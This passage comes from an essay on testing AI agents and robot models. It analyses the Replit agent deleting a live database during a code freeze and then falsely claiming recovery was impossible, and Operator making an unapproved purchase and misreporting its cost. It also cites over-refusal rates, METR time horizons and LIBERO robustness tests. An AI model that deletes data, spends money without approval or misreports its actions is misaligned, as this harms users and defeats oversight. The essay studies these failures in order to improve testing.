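4. The agent replied that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that recovery was impossible.
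5. Lemkin tried to restore the data anyway, and succeeded.

The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Fortune (2025) reports that, when questioned, the agent attributed the deletion to panic. That explanation is more text from the same model, so it is poor evidence of the cause.

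Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and live data, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's documentation.

A fairly simple test could have exposed the agent's behaviour. A tester would give the agent a disposable database, tell it not to change anything, make some queries return nothing, and count how often it made changes anyway. The tester should repeat this late in a long session, since Lemkin had worked with the agent for more than 100 hours. The tester could then ask the agent whether the lost data was recoverable and check its answer against the documentation.

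However, the most useful check would have been a review of the agent's permissions, which could be done without running the model. An engineer would have seen that the agent could delete live data during development. This weakness was in the product around the model, and it exposed Replit's other customers too, because Replit's apps generally used one database for both development and live use.

Vanlightly describes a similar case a few days later, in which a different agent, Gemini CLI, deleted another user's files. Two anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, but the second makes it harder to dismiss the Replit case as a freak accident.

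### The unapproved groceries

Fowler's other experiment with Operator began with a request to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, dates the incident to 7 February 2025, about two weeks after the agent's launch. Fowler's article in the NZ Herald describes the sequence:

1. Fowler gave Operator his address and logged it in to grocery delivery services, where his credit cards were on file.
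2. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a minimum order of $20. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price.
3. It switched to another site, Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer.
4. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had ordered a dozen eggs for $13.19, and the tip and fees brought the total to $31.43.
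5. Operator reported the total as $19.68.

Fowler had not asked Operator to buy anything. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes Operator's written instructions, which required it to ask for final confirmation before submitting a purchase. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and told Fowler it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

OpenAI had tested for this failure before release. According to the system card, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it, across 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI therefore knew that Operator would skip about one confirmation in twelve, and released it to a limited group of users anyway. The average did not show whether Operator was more or less likely than that to ask before it spent money.

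OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a later agent than Operator, breaks down confirmation rates by type of critical action. That agent asked for confirmation 91% of the time overall but 100% before completing a financial transaction. The same breakdown for Operator would have been more useful to Fowler than the average. OpenAI could also have tested Operator on price comparisons with a saved credit card and counted every purchase as a failure.

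The company estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. A 92% confirmation rate would achieve roughly this if Operator were as likely to ask for confirmation when it had misunderstood the task as when it had understood it. The egg purchase suggests that it may have been less likely to ask when it had misunderstood. An agent that mistakes a price comparison for an order may also treat the order as approved, so it could skip the confirmation when the user needs it.

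The sceptic is right that neither incident was a disaster. Fowler lost $31.43, and Lemkin recovered his data. But Lemkin recovered it by disregarding what the agent told him, and an agent with access to a larger account could have spent far more than Fowler's did. Both men were doing ordinary things, and a tester could easily have thought to try a code freeze or a price comparison.

### Designer or deployer

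Some tests are only practical for the model's designer, which can search the training data for missing conditions and test checkpoints to see when a weakness appeared. The designer also has better records of real use. When OpenAI repeated its forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with its own recent data. Outsiders can therefore do useful work, but at a disadvantage, and only the designer can withhold a defective model from everyone.

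The objection is that a general model has no fixed use, so testing it is the deployer's job. Bommasani and colleagues observed that the social impact of a specific system with specific users is easier to reason about than that of a model that could become part of anything. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts AI with paracetamol, which comes in millions of uniform tablets with intended uses and defined risks. Each deployment of an AI system may differ, so laboratory tests have to be paired with tests in context.

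This is a good reason for deployers to test, but designers should test too. Some weaknesses, such as misreading numbers or disregarding a prohibition, matter in many uses, and a designer can look for them without knowing the deployer's business. When OpenAI began offering Operator's model to other developers in March 2025, it could not foresee all their products. It still published the model's 38.1% score on OSWorld, warned that the model was not yet highly reliable outside the browser, and recommended human oversight and isolated environments. A developer planning a desktop product would know from this where to start testing.

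The two incidents suggest a way to divide the work. The table lists deployers twice because the company that builds a product is often not the one that uses it.

| Who | What they control | What they should test |
|---|---|---|
| Designer of the model | Training and release | Whether the model obeys a standing prohibition throughout a long session |
| Deployer that builds a product, such as Replit | Tools, permissions and confirmations | Whether the agent can delete live data or spend money without approval |
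| Deployer that uses the product, such as SaaStr | Its own data and procedures | Whether the agent copes with its records, and whether its backups work |

With Operator, OpenAI was both the designer and the builder of the product, so it could not have passed either job to anyone else.

### The cost of delay

The fifth premise is plausible because a tester can arrange for failures to be harmless. Deleting a disposable database does almost no harm, and a medication reminder with the wrong date can't hurt a fictional patient. But testing takes time, and people who would benefit from the model have to wait. If it would help doctors catch a disease earlier, patients may die because of the delay.

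The comparison can be written as an inequality. Let p be the probability that the model has a serious limit that users would run into, and d the probability that testing would find it. Let H be the harm if users find it first, F the cost of fixing the model or restricting its use, C the cost of testing and D the benefit lost through delay. Testing is worthwhile on average if

p × d × (H − F) > C + D

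Take an invented example in which p is 20%, d is 50%, F and C are $50,000 each and D is $100,000. Testing then pays off if H is above $1.55 million. That is a lot for one small company to lose, but if 1,000 products use the model, it is only $1,550 per product. If D were ten times as large, H would have to exceed $10.55 million. So the objection about benefits is sometimes correct, particularly when a model is useful and its failures are mild.

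Designers can often reduce D by restricting the release instead of postponing it. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse certain high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions, while letting people use it for shopping. But restrictions can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests. In one of the company's tests, Operator refused 45% of them, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the chatbot model it was based on. Designers who count the benefits lost through delay should also count those lost through excessive refusals.

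### False assurance

A passed test may do harm if it makes people less watchful. Suppose that a deployer's staff catch 90% of an agent's errors, but relax after reading a good test report and catch only 50%. The share they miss rises from 10% to 50%, so the agent would have to make fewer than a fifth as many errors for the number missed to fall.

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts, reviewed the literature and concluded that evaluations alone aren't enough to determine whether a foundation model is safe. Developers can choose tests that make their models look good or train the models on the test questions, and even without such manipulation, results may not carry over to real use. Some of the experts also said that companies don't always change their release plans in response to the results.

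These are strong reasons to distrust a bare pass mark but weaker reasons not to test, because people also trust products that nobody has tested properly. A failed test is useful in any case, since it identifies a condition under which the model should not work unsupervised. A pass supports a claim only about the conditions tested and the failure rate that the number of runs could detect. The designer can limit false assurance by publishing those details with the score, and the deployer can do so by keeping its staff's checks in place until it has evidence from its own use.

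### How much testing, and by whom

The five premises concern facts and probabilities, but the conclusion is about what the designer should do. The argument therefore also needs a moral principle, for instance that anyone who can prevent serious harm to others at modest sacrifice should do so. Someone might object that customers who know the risks can accept them. This may be true of an expert who tries out an experimental agent on her own files, but it is less convincing for the 1,206 executives in SaaStr's database, who had no part in the decision to use Replit.

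With that principle added, the argument establishes that the designer owes some search for serious limits, but not how many tests are enough. Nobody owes a search for every limit, because it would never end. The inequality implies that the designer should test more when the harm would be greater or harder to reverse, or when more products depend on the model, and should stop when the burden of another round would outweigh the harm it could be expected to prevent.

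The argument also leaves open who should do the testing. The designer's own staff have the best access, but their employer profits from an early release, so there is a case for letting outsiders test as well. OpenAI gave testers in twenty countries access to Operator before its launch. The argument does not settle whether the law should require any of this.

A designer who can't test a use adequately can exclude it from the operating domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. The designer then has to check that the exclusion works. When OpenAI tested its Operator agent on high-risk tasks that the agent was supposed to refuse, it refused 94%.

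## Why systems that act need more testing, and how much

A system that acts is harder to test than one that only answers, because its mistakes change the situations it faces next. If a kitchen robot grips a mug slightly off-centre, the mug tilts, and every camera image from then on shows a tilted mug. The people who recorded the training demonstrations probably gripped their mugs properly, so the robot has seen few tilted ones and is more likely to make a second mistake, a problem engineers call compounding error.

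### How errors compound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad compounding errors can get for a policy that learns by copying an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. The task lasts T steps, and the harm at each step is scored from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). They proved that the policy's expected total harm exceeds the expert's by at most ε × T².

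The square comes from adding up the consequences of a first mistake, which can happen at any step. After it, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A mistake at the first step then costs T steps, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on:

ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1)/2

If the policy recovered immediately, it would lose only one step per mistake, for a total of ε × T. With an error rate of 0.1%, a policy that always recovers immediately loses an average of 0.01 steps over a 10-step task and 0.1 steps over a 100-step task. A policy that never recovers loses about 0.055 steps over 10 steps and about 5 over 100, so making the task ten times longer multiplies its loss by about 90 instead of ten.

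Most tasks allow some recovery from mistakes, so losses build up more slowly than in the worst case. A driver who drifts towards the kerb can steer back, and a policy can learn to do the same if its training data include some drifting. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed running the learner, recording the situations it reaches and asking the expert what to do in them. With this method, if the expert can recover from a mistake with little extra loss, the learner's total loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, T.

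Testing on held-out demonstrations measures only ε, and two policies with the same ε can perform very differently over a whole task, depending on how well they recover from mistakes. Testers should therefore start some runs in a bad position, for instance with the mug already tilted.

### Success over many steps

In the simplest model of a long task, every step must succeed and steps fail independently. The overall success rate is then the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

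| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the failure rate per step falls by a factor of ten, a system can complete tasks ten times as long with the same overall success rate. Short tests therefore overstate how reliable a system will be on longer tasks. An agent that completes about 90% of its ten-step tasks would complete only about 37% of tasks with 100 steps.

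If the agent checks its work and undoes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate rises from 99% to 99.9% per step, and from 37% to 90% over 100 steps. It can only do this if the mistakes are reversible.

### Time horizons

Steps are an awkward measure of task length for software agents, because one agent may use ten commands where another uses fifty. METR, a research non-profit, instead measures how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than the person.

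METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid professionals to attempt the task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It runs each agent six times on every task, then fits a curve for the probability of success p on a task of human length t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The horizon is the t at which the curve passes through 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

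According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 put the best public models' 50% horizon at about 12 hours and their 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours. METR judged that the companies' unreleased models probably had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of three to four hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only two and a half months later.

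The gap between 12 hours and 1.5 hours is informative. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If λ is that failure rate, its chance of success on a task of length t is e^(−λt), and the length it completes with probability q is −ln(q)/λ. The failure rate cancels when one length is divided by another:

t₈₀ / t₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

t₉₉ / t₅₀ = ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.0145

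If an agent's failure rate were constant, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would complete tasks of nearly four hours 80% of the time and ten-minute tasks 99% of the time. But METR's 80% figure was 1.5 hours, and Metavert finds that the 80% horizon is roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon across recent models. Assuming a constant failure rate therefore makes these agents look more reliable than they are.

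The main reason is probably that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in six runs out of six on fewer than 2% of them. A given model fails some fairly short tasks however often it tries, and these failures lower its 80% horizon.

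The assumption can also fail in other ways. An agent that corrects its own mistakes may do better on long tasks than a constant rate implies, while one that loses track of what it has done, like the taxi network on long journeys, will do worse. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

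METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which many deployers would want. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Extrapolation is no substitute because the estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve. For a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, a curve of METR's type gives a 99% horizon of about 44 seconds. Assuming a constant failure rate that matches the 50% horizon gives about ten minutes.

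Even the 50% figures are now rough. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is so wide because the model succeeds on nearly everything in the suite. After METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Choices in the analysis also matter more than they used to. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. According to Metavert, reviewers also judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

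The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon measured on tasks that a program can score may therefore be a poor guide to how well models do work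 that needs judgement.

### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a system has passed every run of a test. It may still fail sometimes, and the number of runs determines how often. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the highest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

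For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs is p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 50 clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. With one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7, so the bound after 50 runs is about 9%.

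Robot tests are usually much smaller than this. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that typical studies run fewer than 15 trials per task. Even if a robot succeeds in all 15 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 25 trials per task. π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded every time on three tasks for a two-armed robot. The paper reports these results as 100% with a standard error of zero, which is what the usual formula gives when nothing fails, but the true failure rate on each task could still be as high as 11%.

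The rule assumes that the runs are independent, and they often aren't. A tester might run an agent five times on each of ten tasks and see 50 successes. If the agent always gets the same result on the same task, those runs amount to only ten observations, and the failure rate on new tasks could be as high as about 26%, rather than 6%. Runs made before a change to the system, such as a fix for a failure, also can't be counted unless there is good reason to think that the change affected nothing else.

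### How conditions multiply

Liao and colleagues tested a robot arm on three tabletop tasks, varying only the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. The 121 positions, three heights and three viewpoints gave 1,089 combinations per task. After removing the physically impossible ones, the team had 804 for each of two tasks and 723 for the third. It ran all 2,331 at about a minute each, or about 39 hours in total.

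A real kitchen varies in far more than three factors. Adding three kinds of lighting, ten objects and ten wordings of the instruction to one of the 804-combination tasks gives 241,200 combinations. Running each one once would take 167 days without a break, and one run per combination would not be enough to tell whether a failure was bad luck.

A tester who only wants the average failure rate can avoid most of this work. If she draws combinations at random from the mix that the deployer expects, 300 runs without a failure support a claim that the average is below 1%, however many combinations exist. But the average can be low even if one combination always fails. If there is one such combination among 804, testing 300 of them chosen at random will miss it 63% of the time.

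Showing that failures are rare takes a lot of testing, even when only the average failure rate matters. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the best-known calculation of how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet of driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. To estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20%, the same cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

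Crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same method requires only about 1.6 million crash-free miles to show that a car crashes no more often than human drivers do. Testers of other systems can likewise count near misses or small errors, provided these have the same causes as the serious failures. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release through test driving alone. Waymo's robotaxis have since covered a distance close to the first of their totals, but mostly while carrying passengers.

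### Choosing the most informative trials

Liao and colleagues used their 2,331 recorded results to check whether a tester could have learned nearly as much from 100. Their software uses Bayesian active learning. It starts with 30 random combinations and fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, that predicts the robot's score for every untested combination and the uncertainty of each prediction. The software then picks the combination that should be most informative, looks up the result, refits the surrogate and repeats. The version that worked best trains several small networks on the same results and picks combinations for which their predictions differ.

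With actively chosen trials, the surrogate usually matched the best accuracy of random testing using 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. The reduction was 50 to 65 trials when the score also included how well the surrogate estimated its own uncertainty. At a minute per trial, this saves at most about an hour, but it would save more on tasks that take longer. Random testing also performed well, and a few of the active versions did not beat it.

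When the team changed two factors at once, the score fell by roughly the sum of the separate drops. If this held generally, testers could skip most combinations and vary one factor at a time, as researchers often do on simulated benchmarks such as LIBERO. But the experiment covered only three factors on one robot arm, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

The surrogate includes only the factors that the tester has listed, so it can't reveal that glare from a window makes the robot fail if glare isn't on the list. It also tends to predict similar results for similar conditions, so it may miss an isolated failure among successes. Because the software selects doubtful combinations, the share of failures among its trials doesn't estimate the failure rate in use, and the rule of three doesn't apply. To make a claim about that rate, the tester needs a separate set of random runs.

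### Running the policy inside a video model

A simulator can replace many physical trials, but building an accurate one by hand is slow. *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein et al., 2026) uses a video-generating model as the simulator. The robot's policy takes the current camera images and outputs a series of movements, and the video model generates what three cameras would show if the robot made them. The generated images are then fed back to the policy, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 seconds of simulated time.

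Errors compound in the simulator too, because small flaws in one image carry over into the next. To limit this, the researchers also trained the video model to infer the robot's movements from the images. If the inferred movements differ too much from the policy's commands, the software stops the run.

The team trained the simulator on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table, then compared simulated and real runs of seven versions of π0.5, using 36 or 37 matched starting positions for each. People who did not know which videos were real judged whether the robot had followed the instruction, lifted the object and put it in the right place. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.929, and it fell to 0.871 without the rule for stopping bad runs. The correlation was 0.984 for the four versions that did the task from the simulator's training data, and 0.870 for the three that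 did a reversed task, putting rubbish in the utensil bin and utensils in the rubbish.

These correlations are inflated because each combines three criteria of very different difficulty. In the real trials, the policies followed the instruction 45% to 96% of the time but put the object in the right place only 1% to 45% of the time. A simulator that gave all seven policies the real average score for each criterion could not distinguish between them, yet its correlation with the real results would be about 0.76. A high correlation also doesn't show that simulated success rates are close to the real ones, since a simulator that halved every real rate would still have a correlation of 1.

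SC3-Eval is therefore better suited to choosing between versions of a policy than to certifying one. It reproduced the type of failure in individual runs more often than three earlier video simulators, which helps designers diagnose problems. But all the training data came from one physical scene with 12 kinds of object, and the researchers expect the images to deteriorate in much longer episodes. A new kitchen could be beyond the limits of both the policy and the simulator, and the simulator might then show a success that would not happen in reality.

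### Estimating fit from demonstrations

It is cheaper still not to run the policy at all. Zhang, Yakunin and colleagues (2026), in *FlowEval*, estimate how well a robot model suits a new setting from a small set of successful demonstrations recorded there. Their method works for models trained by flow matching, which produce a movement by starting with random noise and shifting it step by step towards a plausible action. Given the noise z and the action A that the demonstrator took, the correct direction is z − A, up to a sign convention. FlowEval compares it with the direction u that the model predicts:

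error = ‖u − (z − A)‖²

A large error means the model predicted the demonstrated action poorly. Across four model families and seven datasets, errors were higher in settings absent from a model's pretraining than in settings that were included.

The researchers then fine-tuned two models on 17 simulated kitchen tasks, using 50, 150 or 500 demonstrations per task. The error before fine-tuning correlated with how much success rates changed with more demonstrations. They found no such relationship for models pretrained on data from the simulated kitchens. A deployer could use the method to judge roughly whether a model will need much more data, but it does not yet predict how many demonstrations the model would need to reach, say, 90% success.

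The evidence has some limitations. With 500 demonstrations, 29.4% of the training runs for one model collapsed, and the researchers excluded them. A lower error didn't always mean a higher success rate after fine-tuning, especially when the new robot represented its movements differently.

FlowEval also has the limitation that Ross and Bagnell's result describes. It scores the model only in situations that a successful demonstrator reached, so it measures something like ε but not recovery. A model could match every demonstration closely and still be unable to handle a tilted mug.

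### Sharing test sites

RoboColosseum addresses the shortage of places to test. Nguyen and colleagues connected robots at 124 sites, including homes in Malaysia, factories in China, and offices and canteens in Singapore. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, paid operators compared five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. For each comparison, an operator invented a task from whatever was at hand, and two systems attempted it in turn on the same robot. The operator didn't know which system was which.

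Because some tasks are much harder than others, the team estimates an ability θ for each system and a difficulty β for each task from all the results together:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Beating another system on a hard task counts for more than a raw success rate would suggest. The operators made 5,699 comparisons, and no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. Testers working in only one tidy laboratory might well have missed how low these rates are.

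The project also saved trials because its software favoured pairs of systems whose order was still uncertain. This method matched the full ranking on about 90% of pairs after 400 to 500 comparisons, while random pairing needed about 1,000. With eight systems there are 28 pairs, so 90% agreement still leaves about three in the wrong order.

Rankings from different sites did not always agree. The researchers repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. For two kinds of robot, the two rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs of systems. For the SO-101, a cheap single arm, they agreed on only 59%, where chance would give 50%. The ranking also changed with fine-tuning. Without task-specific training, π0.5 ranked last of the five vision-language-action models on the Franka, a research arm. After fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations per task, it ranked first, although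 the two sets of tasks were different.

A ranking can help a deployer decide which system to try first, but even the top system may be far too unreliable to use. RoboColosseum also can't locate any system's limit precisely, because each system attempts a given task only once and a single failure may be bad luck.

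## Changing one condition at a time: robot models

A simple way to look for a robot model's limits is to start with a task it does well, change one condition and see whether it still succeeds. This controlled change is called a perturbation. Because everything else stays the same, a clear drop in success over enough runs was probably caused by that change. Simulators suit these tests because a program can move a mug or tilt a camera by an exact amount and rerun the episode. Much of this work on vision-language-action models uses one simulated benchmark, LIBERO.

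### The LIBERO benchmark

In LIBERO, a simulated robot arm does small household jobs, most of them on a table, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, presented 130 of these tasks. Most later tests use 40 of them, in four groups of ten:

| Group | What differs between its tasks |
|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Where the bowl that the robot must pick up is standing |
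| LIBERO-Object | Which item the robot must put in the basket |
| LIBERO-Goal | What the robot must do, with the same objects in the same places |
| LIBERO-10 | Several of these at once, in longer tasks |

Each task has an instruction, a range of starting positions for the objects, and a goal written as logical conditions, such as On(bowl, plate). The simulator ends the episode when all the conditions are true. For training, people demonstrated each task 50 times by steering the arm.

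Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should not forget the earlier ones. Testing the robot on tasks it has already learned makes sense for that purpose. But developers of vision-language-action models adopted LIBERO as a general measure of skill, fine-tuning their models on the demonstrations and then testing them on the same tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the instruction, objects, surroundings and goal are identical in training and testing. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts a person can hardly see.

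In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues compared the task descriptions in the LIBERO-Object benchmark with its 50 stored starting states per task. According to the descriptions, the target object can start anywhere within a 5 cm square. But in six of the ten tasks it starts at the same point every time, and in the other four its position varies by less than 2 cm.

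To find out whether this matters, the researchers wrote a program that receives no camera image and no instruction. It reaches for the target's average stored position and carries whatever it grasps to the basket's average position. On one task, it put a can of soup in the basket in 25 of 30 runs. When the researchers spread the can's position over the full square, it succeeded in only 10. When given the can's true position, it succeeded in all 30, so the arm could handle the new positions. The experiment shows that a robot could score well on this task without using the camera image or the instruction, but it covers only one task and does not show that any trained model uses this shortcut.

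### Moving objects and changing the task

LIBERO-PRO makes five kinds of change to the 40 tasks, one at a time. It alters the objects' colour, texture or size, rewords the instruction, moves the task to different surroundings, makes objects swap places, or changes the task itself. The changed tasks use only objects and actions that appear in the training data. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, an openly available model with about 7 billion parameters, and two models from Physical Intelligence, π0 and its successor π0.5. They ran 50 episodes per task. Averaged over the four groups, the success rates were:

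| Model | No change | Object's look | Wording | Surroundings | Positions | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 97% | 93% | 97% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 92% | 90% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 96% | 96% | 53% | 21% | 1% |

A fault in the test, described below, may explain some of the zeros in the last column.

π0.5's results for moved objects varied greatly from task to task. On LIBERO-Goal it averaged 38%, but no single task had a success rate near that. It succeeded at least 88% of the time on four of the tasks and never on the other six.

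When the researchers removed the target object, the arm made nearly the same movements and grasped at the empty space. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, it put the soup in the basket instead. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it put the salad dressing in the basket as usual. The model could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

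Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models were replaying memorised movements. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, notes that observations like these do not by themselves establish memorisation. This caution is sensible because an arm that ignores a missing can may still adjust its movements when the can is present.

### Cameras, starting poses and other changes

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table shows the success rates of π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA.

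| Factor | What the researchers changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Camera | Distance (up to double), position around the scene (15° to 75°) or direction (2° to 10°) | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Starting pose | The angles of the arm's joints at the start | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Wording | Longer or more roundabout instructions | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 79.6% | 85.8% |
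| Background | Textures of the room and the work surface | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Image quality | Several kinds of blur, and fog | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a different position for the target | 70.4% | 77.1% |

Changing the arm's starting pose harmed both models' performance the most, though a person doing the same jobs would barely notice such a change. A new pose puts the arm off the path the demonstrators took, so the model has to find its own way back from the first step.

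The camera result has a simpler explanation. Many of these robots have one camera that watches the whole scene and another on the wrist, and the researchers moved only the scene camera. Under these changes, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded 59.7% of the time, while the version without one succeeded 16.8% of the time. When the researchers blacked out the scene camera completely, three models still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

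π0 succeeded 70.4% of the time under layout changes in LIBERO-Plus but never when objects swapped places in LIBERO-PRO. This may partly be because the LIBERO-Plus figure combines extra objects on the table, which made little difference to π0, with moves of the target, which did much more harm. The size of the move probably matters too. To interpret a claim that a model is "robust to layout", readers therefore need to know what moved and how far.

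### Whether the models read the instruction

OpenVLA-OFT performed surprisingly well on reworded instructions, including one that called a plate a "flat surface used for holding food". Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the model might understand language well, pick out keywords, or ignore the words.

They first gave the model a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO-Object but dropped considerably on the long tasks. They then changed both the instruction and the goal, for instance from alphabet soup to butter, while keeping the scene the same, and success fell almost to zero. In the recordings they examined, the arm usually went for the original object, so the model's apparent robustness to wording came largely from ignoring the instruction.

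Fei and colleagues conclude that almost all of the models ignore instructions, but their results suggest that OpenVLA-OFT does so only when the camera image reveals the task. In LIBERO-Goal, the ten tasks share one scene, so a model that ignored the instructions would do about one task in ten. Even with perfect scores on the other three groups, it would average less than 80%. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 97.1%, so it must use the instructions when it needs them. With reworded instructions, it succeeded 99.0% of the time on LIBERO-Object but only 53.2% on LIBERO-Goal, which fits this explanation.

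The models probably learned to use the instruction only where the training scene alone did not show which task to do. Even then, they may treat the instruction as a label without understanding it. Liu and colleagues found an early hint of this in 2023, when policies learned no better from task descriptions than from task numbers.

Anyone who tests robustness to wording should therefore also test the model on the same scene with a blank instruction and with a different command. A model that passes the rewording test because it understands the instruction should fail when the instruction is blank and succeed at the different command.

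### When two conditions change together

Let s₀₀ be a model's success rate with neither of two changes, s₁₀ and s₀₁ its rates with one of them, and s₁₁ its rate with both. Fei and colleagues measure the interaction as a covariance among successful runs, which simplifies to

Δ = (s₁₁ × s₀₀ − s₁₀ × s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)²

Δ is zero if each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. It is negative if each change removes a larger fraction when the other is present.

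For OpenVLA-OFT, s₀₀ was about 97%. The model succeeded 85.75% of the time with a new background and 57.3% with a new camera position. If the changes did not interact, it should succeed 0.8575 × 0.573 / 0.971 ≈ 51% of the time with both, but its actual success rate was only 37.7%. Δ was negative for all 15 pairs of factors tested, and for 12 of them the difference was larger than chance would easily explain.

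Liao and colleagues had found on a real robot arm that the drops in success rate from two changes roughly add up, but these results do not fit that rule. The new background lowered the success rate by about 11 percentage points and the new camera position by about 40, but together they lowered it by 59. For a new camera position and a new starting pose, the separate drops add up to 98 points, which would leave almost no successes, yet the model succeeded 19% of the time. A tester who has measured each change separately can make a rough guess about a combination, but should test the important combinations directly.

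### One limit as a curve

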